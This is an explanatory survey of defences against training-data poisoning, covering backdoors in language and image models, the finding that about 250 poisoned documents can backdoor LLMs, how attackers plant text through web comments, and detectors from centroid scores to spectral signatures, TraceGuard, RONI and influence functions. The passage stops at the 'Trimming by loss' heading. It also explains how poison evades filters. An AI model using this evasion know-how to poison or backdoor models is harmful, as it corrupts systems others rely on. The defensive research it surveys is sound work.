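# Detecting and rejecting poisoned training data: methods, computing cost and the two-class limit

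## What poisoned training data does and how rejecting it is meant to help

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves differently from one trained on honest data. One family of defences, detection and rejection, tries to find and remove the poison examples before or during training. Researchers mostly call this data sanitization.

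### Examples, labels, loss and gradients

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Each example in its training set consists of features and a label. The features are a list of numbers that describe the input. For an email, they might be counts of each dictionary word. The label is the answer the model should give, such as "spam" or "legitimate". A linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind, has one weight per feature, and training means finding good weights. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "spam" if the total is positive and "legitimate" if it is negative.

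The loss measures how badly the current weights do on an example. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) mainly uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·t), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and t is the classifier's total. A spam email with a total of 2 has a loss of 0. With a total of 0.5 the loss is 0.5, and with a total of −3, where the classifier would confidently deliver the email to the inbox, it is 4. Training looks for weights that make the average loss small, usually with a penalty on large weights, called regularization.

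The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Many training programs work by repeatedly taking small steps against the gradient. With the hinge loss, whenever an example's loss is above zero, a step adds a small multiple of y times the example's features to the weights. Each badly fitted example therefore moves the weights in its own direction, and moves them further if its feature values are large. The calculation is the same whether or not the label is correct, so an attacker can shift the weights by adding mislabelled examples.

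### Three kinds of attack

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the three main kinds of poisoning with the same example, a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

- An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. The poison examples swing the boundary between the two classes around, and stop signs in general start to come out as speed limits.
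- A targeted attack causes errors on a few chosen inputs. The model misreads one particular stop sign and goes on classifying the others correctly.
- A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch stuck on the sign. The poison examples show the trigger together with the attacker's preferred label, and the model learns to connect the two. Later the attacker has to put the trigger on a real sign.

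Only indiscriminate attacks show up as lower accuracy on a clean test set, so good test accuracy is no evidence that a training set is free of targeted poison or backdoors.

### Who can insert data

An attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that trains on user data, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They assume that the attacker can add examples but cannot change existing ones. This is reasonable for product reviews or social media feedback, where new data arrive constantly and changing old data would require breaking into the system. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish active attacks, in which outsiders send examples directly to a chatbot or spam filter, from passive ones, in which they put corrupted material on the web and wait for a scraper to collect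 it. Their example of an active attack is sending the spam filter SpamBayes spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. If those messages enter the training set labelled as spam, the filter starts to block ordinary correspondence.

Attackers can also poison datasets that a developer obtains from someone else. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Developers often get data for fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

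A tiny amount of poisoned data can be enough to compromise a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked almost equally well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

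*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often an attacker could get text into a training set by posting comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, carried comments. Some 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. At rates of that order, an attacker would have to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which automated posting could do. The study simulated the attack on stored pages, and sites that block bots would lower the success rate.

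*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of AI have built to waste crawlers' time or feed them false material. It found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, and one page, captured in 2025, in FineWeb, a published training set. The tools' developers ran all three sources themselves, and nobody trained a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. Two thirds of the code samples from one service contained invented or misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of that service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. Filters of this sort check a document's form and were not built to find poison, so a developer who has run them has not screened for it.

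### The four steps of detection and rejection

Koh and colleagues set out a procedure that many defences share.

1. Fit a detector to the untrusted data. In the simplest version, the defender takes all the examples with a given label and computes the average of their features, the class centroid.
2. Give every example a suspicion score. Here the score is the distance between the example and the centroid of the class named on its label.
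3. Set a threshold and remove every example that scores above it. The defender may choose the threshold so that a fixed share of each class goes, say the most suspicious 5%.
4. Train the model on what is left, with the ordinary training algorithm.

Other detectors use a different measure in the first two steps, such as the distance to an example's nearest neighbours or a trial model's loss on that example. The remaining steps are the same.

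This procedure finds outliers, which are examples that differ from the rest by the chosen measure. An outlier may be a clean example, such as a photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow. The defender doesn't learn from the procedure whether an attack has taken place, and always removing the top 5% of each class means removing 5% of a clean dataset too.

### Why poison should stand out, and why it may not

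Removing outliers is meant to help because an attacker has to supply examples that differ from the clean ones to change the model much, and a detector can measure that difference. If a poison example looks just like the clean ones, training on it has roughly the same effect as training on one more clean example, so the model barely changes. Cinà and colleagues give the same rationale for the whole class of sanitization defences.

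The hinge-loss arithmetic supports the argument strongly for indiscriminate attacks, where a few poison examples must outweigh the pull of many clean ones, so each must pull unusually hard or in an unusual direction. The argument seems weaker for backdoors. Hardly any clean documents contain the trigger phrase, so little in the clean data pulls the other way. This is probably part of the reason 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size Souly and colleagues tried.

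Even when poisoned data has to differ from clean data, the detector might not measure the property that differs. The faulty code that Zhang and colleagues collected differs from real code in whether it works, so a detector that looks only at syntax and formatting would miss the difference.

The other weak point is the first step, because the defender has no clean copy of the data and must set up the detector using the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 clean examples of a class average 0 on some feature, that one of them is at −3, and that an attacker adds 30 poison examples at 4. The poison is 4 from the true centre and the clean example is 3, so the poison looks more suspicious. But the defender computes the centroid from all 130 examples and gets about 0.9. The poison is now 3.1 away and the clean example 3.9, so a threshold between the two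 would remove the clean example and keep the poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues measured the size of this effect on a task with images of handwritten 1s and 7s. They first gave the defender the true centroids, which no real defender has, and calculated that adding 30 poison examples for every 100 clean ones could push the error to about 7% at most. When the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack with the same amount of poison raised the error to 40%. With no more than 5 poison examples per 100 clean ones, they could still certify that the realistic defence held up. So fitting the detector to untrusted data may do little harm when poison is scarce, and can ruin the defence when it is plentiful. (Both of the papers by these three researchers count poison against the clean data. The 30% in this experiment is a poison fraction ε of about 23% if one counts it,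 as is more usual, as a share of the whole training set.)

### Removing examples and limiting their influence

A defender can also keep every example in the training set and adjust the training procedure so that no small group of examples can affect the model much. Cinà and colleagues call this robust training. One version splits the data into many small subsets, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote among their predictions, so a few poison examples can corrupt only a few votes. Another is differentially private training, developed to protect people's privacy. It limits how much any single example can affect the result, and Goldblum and colleagues note that this also gives some resistance to poison. Stronger regularization is a third option, but it is less dependable. Koh and colleagues found that it can make a model easier to attack.

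Rejection requires access to the data but no change to the training algorithm, and it leaves a smaller dataset that other people can inspect and use for other models. Limiting the influence of poisoned data requires control over training and leaves the poison in the dataset. Either approach could support a claim that a model is robust, but only rejection can support a claim that a dataset has been cleaned.

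Many robust training methods also reject data. Cinà and colleagues list under robust training a method that leaves out an example if training on it noticeably lowers accuracy, which is rejection in the ordinary sense. They also include Sever, which alternates between fitting a model and discarding the examples that look most suspicious under it. They acknowledge that some defences fit several of their groups. The term "robust learning method" is best read as describing the goal of getting a good model despite some arbitrary data. A method may reach that goal by removing outliers, limiting their influence, or both.

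### Two limits

The first limit is that the computation has to be repeated. When new examples arrive, the centroids move, which changes the scores and possibly which examples should be removed. If the score depends on a trial model, that model has to be trained again. Finding poison late is worse, because the model has already learned from it, and Graf and colleagues warn that models trained on web-scale data may have to be retrained from scratch. Attackers can also move quickly. The poisoning service that Zhang and colleagues studied announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), some earlier defences take too much computation to run even once on a large dataset.

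The second limit is that much of the evidence comes from problems with only two classes. Koh and colleagues chose binary tasks "for simplicity" and wrote that their ideas generalize to more classes. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise said that their framework covers the multiclass case, but they analysed two-class models, and their digit task uses only two of the ten digits in its collection. These claims may well be right, but saying that a method extends to ten classes is much weaker support than testing it on ten. Some of the detectors also depend on there being exactly two classes. One of them measures how far an example lies from its class centroid along the line that joins the two centroids. With three classes there are three such lines, and the defender has to decide how to use them.

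## Scoring examples by how unusual they look

The simplest suspicion scores use only an example's features and, in some cases, its label. Koh and colleagues tested four of these, along with a fifth score that uses a trained model's loss. Here x is the list of an example's features, c is the centroid of its own class, c′ is the centroid of the other class, and ‖ ‖ denotes straight-line distance.

### Four distance scores

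The centroid score, ‖x − c‖, needs only the labels and one average per class. It weights every feature equally, whether or not the feature helps tell the classes apart.

The slab score is |(c − c′) · (x − c)|, where the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results. It counts an example's distance from its own centroid only along the line that joins the two centroids. Suppose the centroid of legitimate mail is at (0, 0) and that of spam is at (4, 0). A message at (0, 9) labeled "legitimate" has a centroid score of 9 and a slab score of 0. A message at (3, 0) with the same label has a centroid score of 3 but a slab score of 12, because it is close to the spam. A filter that applies both scores can catch either message. Steinhardt and colleagues introduced the slab score and studied it alongside the centroid score.

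The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to its k-th closest neighbour in the dataset. Koh and colleagues set k to 5. The defender has to keep the whole dataset to compute the score, but it works for classes that have no single centre. For example, legitimate mail might consist of invoices and football chat, with the centroid in the empty space between them. A poison example in that space would have a low centroid score and a high nearest-neighbour score. In Koh and colleagues' formula, neighbours may come from either class, so a spam message falsely labelled as legitimate can score low because it is close to correctly labelled spam. Searching only among examples with the same label avoids this.

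The subspace score is ‖x − Px‖, where Px is the point closest to x in a flat, low-dimensional subspace that the defender fits to the data. The features of clean examples tend to vary together. For example, if "meeting" and "agenda" usually appear in the same emails, most messages lie near a line in the plane of those two word counts, and a message with twenty uses of "agenda" and none of "meeting" lies far from it. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the directions along which the data extend furthest. Koh and colleagues keep just enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared size. The score doesn't depend on labels, so it cannot detect a false label on an ordinary message.

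### An example on a line

The defender usually has to fit these scores to data that include the poison. For example, suppose a class has clean points at 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker adds copies of a poison point at 10. For simplicity, the nearest-neighbour score here uses k = 1.

| Points in the class | Centroid | Highest centroid score | Highest nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 6 (poison) | 7 (poison) |
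| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 (poison) | 1 (clean points) |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 5 (clean point at 1) | 1 (clean points) |

Both methods give a single poison point the highest score. With two copies, the nearest-neighbour score fails, because each copy has a neighbour at distance 0 and the poison gets the lowest scores in the class. The centroid score still ranks the poison highest then, but three copies pull the centroid so close to them that the clean point at 1 scores 5 and the poison only 4.

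A larger k makes the filter harder to evade, because the attacker needs k + 1 identical copies to get a score of zero (six when k is 5). But genuine groups of k or fewer similar examples then also look isolated, and an attacker who knows the filter can still coordinate the poison to form a large enough cluster.

Trusted data solve the problem more thoroughly. If the defender computes the centroid from the three clean points alone, it stays at 2, and every poison copy scores 8 however many there are. The distance from the poison to the nearest trusted point also stays at 7. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) computes the centroids for its centroid and slab scores from a separate initialization set that the attacker cannot alter.

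### Filtering with a trusted sample

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a defender can check a small part of the data by hand. The defender divides this trusted sample by class, fits a detector to each class and uses it to score the trusted examples in that class. The defender then sets each class's threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, for example, the defender expects to lose about 1% of clean examples. The filter removes every new example that scores above the threshold for its class.

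They compared several detectors on two tasks, a spam dataset with 54 features and images of handwritten 1s and 7s with 784. One detector used the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour. Another, the local outlier factor, compares how densely packed an example's surroundings are with how densely packed its neighbours' surroundings are. The attacker added 20 poison examples for every 100 clean ones. These are the resulting test errors, with thresholds at the 99th percentile:

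| Filter | Spam, no poison | Spam, with poison | Digits, no poison | Digits, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Fifth nearest neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

Both filters undid the damage on spam, and they prevented most of it on digits, though the error there was still nearly twice its normal level. The local outlier factor was also erratic on digits. The error rose to 15.5% when the threshold was set at the 90th percentile, which removes more examples. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to density being hard to estimate when there are many features.

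These experiments favoured the defender in two ways. The attack maximized damage without accounting for any filter, so the poison ended up far from the clean data. The trusted sample was also as large as the training set (200 examples each for spam, 800 each for digits), so the defender could have trained on the trusted sample alone.

The number of features also affects plain distances. Suppose every feature of a clean example varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With two features, clean examples lie about 1.3 from the centroid on average, while a poison example shifted by 5 on one feature lies about 5 away. With 784 features, clean examples lie about 28 from the centroid, give or take 0.7, and the same shift raises the distance only to about 28.4. The shift would still change the slab score if it lay along the line between the centroids. Real pixels are far from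 independent, which is probably why the nearest-neighbour distance still worked fairly well on the digits.

With a few dozen features and a trusted sample, any of these detectors is worth trying. With hundreds of features, plain distances look safer than density estimates. The slab and subspace scores have an advantage there if the directions they ignore are irrelevant, though the subspace score also needs strongly correlated features.

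### Flipped labels and label correction

An attacker who can change labels but not features does less damage and is harder to catch. When Paudice and colleagues flipped randomly chosen labels in the spam data, the error at the 20% level was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. The flipped examples were genuine messages, and on average they were closer to the class they were falsely assigned to than the optimized poison was.

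For this attack, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu proposed correcting labels instead of discarding examples (*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, 2018). Their procedure finds each training example's k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the procedure assigns the label to the example. In their tests, the researchers set the threshold to 0.5 and chose k using a small trusted validation set.

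The researchers tested the method on three two-class tasks with 100 training examples each. Flipping 20% of the labels, chosen to do the most harm, multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam. After correction the error was close to normal on all three, though still slightly higher on digits. On clean data the correction made the classifier slightly worse, presumably because it mislabelled some genuine examples near the boundary between the classes. The method also relies on most of an example's neighbours having honest labels. If an attacker flips most of the labels in a neighbourhood, the method would change the remaining honest ones to match. The researchers leave such colluding attack points to future work.

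### From raw features to a network's representations

Distance scores on raw features work poorly for detecting backdoors in images, because a trigger of a few pixels barely changes the distance between two photographs, while a different background can change it a lot. From about 2018, researchers therefore began to compute the scores inside a trained neural network. Each layer of the network turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called activations. The activations of a late layer serve as a representation of the input, in which photographs of the same kind of object tend to lie close together. If the network has learned a backdoor, the trigger decides the output, so it should also change the representation a lot.

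Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect in the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred representations spread out most (the top singular vector, v).
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction, ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is its representation and r̄ the class average.
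5. Remove the highest scorers from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poison examples the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remainder.

Poisoned examples can change the direction in which a class's representations vary most, which makes them easier to detect. Suppose poison makes up a share ε of a class, and its average representation lies a distance D from the clean average. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. If that is large enough, the direction of greatest variance roughly follows this line, and the poison lies far out along it. Tran and colleagues proved that D² ≥ 6σ²/ε is sufficient to separate almost all the poison from almost all the clean examples, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Scarcer poison must therefore be much more distinctive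 for the guarantee to apply. D must be at least about 11σ when poison makes up 5% of the class, and about 77σ when it makes up 0.1%.

A spectral signature score is high for examples that lie far along the first main direction of spread, while the subspace score is high for examples that lie off the main directions. The better choice depends on whether the poisoned examples are numerous and distinctive enough to produce a main direction of their own.

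The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 images, each with a small trigger, to one class. In the main results, the poisoned networks put between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images into the attacker's class. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poison images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied class of pets. It failed on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak.

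The method also removes many clean images. With an upper limit of 250 poison examples and ten classes, step 5 removes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Later attacks weakened the signature. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method found no poison in most of the class pairs tested, even though the defender knew which class to search.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network puts poisoned and genuine examples in the same class for different reasons. A real speed-limit sign activates the features of speed-limit signs. A stop sign with a trigger sticker and a false label activates the features of stop signs plus those of the sticker. The two groups should therefore form separate clusters, which the defender can find without any trusted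 data:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
2. Separate the activations by class and compress each list to ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances are more informative in few dimensions.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.
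4. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this step. One compares the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the new network assigns more of them to some other class than to their labelled class, the cluster counts as poison.

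Only the third test, reclassification, separated poisoned from clean classes in every case. In a class of road-warning signs that was about 30% poison, the clusters held 29% and 71% of the examples, but some clean classes of digits also split 30 to 70. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poison. In the reclassification test, the new network assigned 1% of the excluded examples to their labelled class when the class was poisoned, and all of them when it was clean.

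On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering achieved an F1 of 99.96%. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison. The same clustering on raw pixels achieved 15.8%. The method made no errors on road signs, or on film reviews with a fixed signature as the trigger. But in all these tests, poison made up at least a tenth of the target class and the triggers were conspicuous. If only one example in a thousand were poison, a two-way split of the class would more likely follow a natural division among the clean examples. According to the 2021 overview, subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, can also leave clean and poisoned representations mixed together.

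### Neighbour scores for images with captions

Researchers still use outlier scores on representations. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the spectral method for models of program code, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes representation outliers as a common basis for removing poison. But datasets of images with captions need a different design because they have no class labels for grouping examples.

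Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, returned to the nearest-neighbour score to detect backdoor examples in the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns to place an image and its caption close together in a shared representation space. They first trained a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then drew random batches and measured each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the batch. They also tried local density ratios, which divide that distance by the corresponding distances of the neighbours.

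Random batches reduce the problem of duplicates. If 0.01% of the data is poison, a batch of 1,024 examples contains 0.1 poison examples on average, so a poison example rarely has another one near it. The distances of poison examples shrink as the poison fraction grows, but the researchers report that detection remained effective up to 10%.

The AUC is the probability that a poison example scores higher than a clean one, where 50% is chance. Against ten attacks that poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data, the k-th neighbour distance had AUCs of 96.8% to nearly 100% when the image network was a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, most AUCs were above 90%, but the AUC was 78% against an attack with several triggers and targets and 69% against one that left the captions unchanged. The defender can detect poison with ResNet-50 and then train any other network on the filtered data.

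The same group also ran the detector on a public dataset that nobody had deliberately poisoned. The highest-scoring images included 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. The group recovered a trigger pattern resembling the cake from a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset from the same source. Adding this pattern to other photographs made the model answer with the cake caption 98.9% of the time, so a working backdoor doesn't prove that anyone attacked the training data.

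### Agreement between rankings: TraceGuard

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, combine several measures of how an image and its text relate to the rest of the corpus. They use publicly available image and text networks, so the defender does not have to train the model under attack first. The method computes six features for every example:

- Neighbour support is the average similarity between an example's text and the texts of the ten examples with the most similar images. A second version swaps the roles of image and text, which makes two features.
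- The support gap measures how much less similar the neighbours are in one medium than in the other.
- Neighbour disagreement compares the examples reached by moving to image neighbours and then to text neighbours with those reached in the opposite order.
- Text-span frequency is the share of the corpus that contains the example's most common short phrase.
- Erasure gain is the largest increase in neighbour support from deleting one phrase of the text.

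Suppose an attacker captions a photograph of a dog "a photo of a banana". The most similar images have captions about dogs, so neighbour support is low, and deleting "banana" may raise it. If many poison examples use the phrase, its frequency also rises.

TraceGuard turns the features into five rankings and counts how many of them have each example in their top tenth. It then chooses the ranking whose top examples also rank highly in the others. It tries selecting different shares p of the corpus from the top of that ranking, from 1% to 70%, and computes the contrast for each, which is the average count inside the selected set minus the average count outside it. Among shares with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the largest p × (contrast − 2). For example, a 5% set with a contrast of 4 would score 0.10 and a 10% set with a contrast of 2.5 would score 0.05, so TraceGuard would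 select the smaller set.

A final step revises the selection by searching it for uncommon phrases that recur. It can then add other examples that contain those phrases and take out examples that don't. If no phrase qualifies, it checks whether a sharp drop in feature values separates a small group at the top of a ranking from the rest. On one attack, this revision raised the share of poison removed from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean examples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

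Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. Huang and colleagues' detector removed only 7.4% of the poison. It removed 4.8% in a patch-trigger attack, although it had detected attacks of that kind almost perfectly in Huang and colleagues' own tests. The two studies used different amounts of data, among other differences, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a published detection rate will carry over to a new corpus.

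A high removal rate did not always stop the attack either. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison in a separate control experiment reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the 8.7% that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack.

Li and colleagues report several other weaknesses:

- On corpora with no poison, the filter still removed 5% to 10% of the examples, and 20% when the corpus mixed several sources.
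- Switching from one public network to another reduced the share of poison removed from 100% to 1% for an attack called BadCLIP++.
- When four attacks were present at once, the filter missed almost all the BadCLIP++ poison.
- An attacker who knew the method could evade it in some cases by varying the wording of the poison.

They also varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison. The filter found none of it at any of the four non-zero poison fractions tested below 5%, although it removed 10% of the corpus each time. Scarcity alone cannot explain this, because the filter caught all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main comparison, where the published removal rates imply a poison fraction of only about 0.3%. The two tests used different samples for their corpora, so the result seems to depend heavily on which clean examples surround the poison.

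### Poison that looks ordinary

Poisoned text for language models may not look unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data and found that most configurations caught no poison and the best F1 was 37.8%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones, meaning that a language model rated them as more probable. A filter for improbable text would therefore tend to remove clean examples first. Some newer filters for fine-tuning data, such as *GradSentry* (2026), use the gradient that each example produces in the model instead of how its text looks.

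## Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Poison that looks ordinary still has to change the model, or the attacker gains nothing. A detector can therefore score each example by its effect on the model rather than by how unusual it looks. The most direct way to measure that effect is to train the model with and without the example and compare the results. Doing this for every example takes many training runs, so later methods estimate the effect from each example's loss or gradient in a model trained on all the data.

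### Reject On Negative Impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) presents Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defense designed to protect the SpamBayes filter from dictionary attacks. In these attacks, the poison is spam full of ordinary words (98,568 of them in one version). In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages made up of words common in newsgroup posts caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

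RONI tests each candidate message before it enters the training set:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing pool as a small training set, and 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count the mistakes that each filter makes on the validation set, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this with new samples until there are five trials, and average the differences.
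5. Reject the candidate if it increases the number of mistakes by more than a threshold.

The training sets have to be small because one candidate makes up almost 5% of a set of 21 messages, but its effect would be too small to notice in a set of 10,000.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those numbers rejects every attack message and none of the ordinary spam. The gap is fairly narrow for such a crude attack, though, and Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

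RONI failed completely against focused attacks, which target one future message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid could send spam containing the names of the competitor's products and employees, so that the filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the words in the target message, a focused attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. RONI misses the attack because the 50 validation messages are unlikely to contain those names, so accuracy on the validation set hardly changes. It should miss a backdoor for the same reason, unless the trigger appears in the validation set.

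The method also relies on a single poison example doing visible harm. A dictionary message can do that because one email can contain every word. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tried RONI on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Each example had only a small effect. In one test on house prices, the model trained after RONI had an error 18% higher than the model with no defence.

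### Starting from a known mistake

A defender who has already found an input that the model gets wrong can look for the training examples responsible. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) adapted RONI for this purpose in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, calling their version targeted RONI (tRONI). tRONI draws several small subsets of the training data, all of which produce classifiers that label the target input correctly. It then adds a candidate training example to each subset, retrains, and rejects the candidate if the share of new classifiers that get the target wrong exceeds a threshold. It repeats this over the whole training set several times, lowering the threshold each time, so it removes the most harmful examples first.

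tRONI needs the target and its true label, so it is a tool for investigating an incident. It also tests examples one at a time, so it can miss poison examples that work only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives the target a total of 1.0 and gets it wrong only if the total falls below 0. If each poison example lowers the total by 0.15, one leaves it at 0.85 and the prediction doesn't change, while seven together lower it to −0.05. tRONI would accept each of the seven unless the subset it was added to already contained most of the others. Suciu and colleagues used this principle in an attack called StingRay, which got past their own defence.

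### Influence functions

RONI and tRONI retrain the model for every candidate. An influence function estimates each candidate's effect on the model from a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning from statistics, where it dates to about 1980.

Removing one of n training examples amounts to lowering its weight in the average loss by 1/n. If n is large, this is a tiny change, and calculus can predict how the model's weights respond to it. The predicted change in the weights when example z leaves the training set is

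(1/n) · H⁻¹ g(z),

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights. H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss is nearly flat in the direction in which z pulls, the other examples barely resist, and removing z moves the weights a long way.

The points 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the previous section show how the formula works. The model here is a single number θ, and its loss on each point x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the average, 4. The gradient for the point at 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing that point will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the average drops from 4 to 2. The estimate is a quarter too small because there are only four points. With 10,000 points, it would be 0.01%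 too small.

To compute a suspicion score, the defender also needs test examples. Multiplying the predicted change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that example's loss. If removing z would lower the loss, z is harmful for that test example. For a neural network, H is far too large to write out, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once and reuse it for every training example.

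Koh and Liang checked the estimates on images of all ten handwritten digits. For a test image that a simple classifier had misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The theory assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates were still informative for one network.

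An influence score has an advantage over tRONI for finding poison, because it is continuous and can register the shift of 0.15 that changes no prediction. But genuine examples can also be harmful. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s, they found many genuine, correctly labeled 7s that made the model less confident about a particular test 7. Averaging the score over many test examples should cancel out most of these accidental effects, but it also dilutes the effect of poison aimed at one input.

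*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence of this kind for language models that summarize documents. The defender fine-tunes a model of 400 million parameters on the suspect data and estimates the influence of every training pair (a document and its summary) on 1,000 clean documents. With an approximation called DataInf, this takes under an hour on one graphics processor. A second filter examines the meaning of the pairs with the highest average influence, and the defence then reverses the training on the poison it has found. Averaging suits the attack it targets, which biases summaries generally. A backdoor would probably be harder to find this way if none of the 1,000 documents contained its trigger.

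A defender can also use the scores without discarding any data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find the training text that makes a language model produce toxic output, then penalizes the model during training for learning from it.

### Trimming by loss

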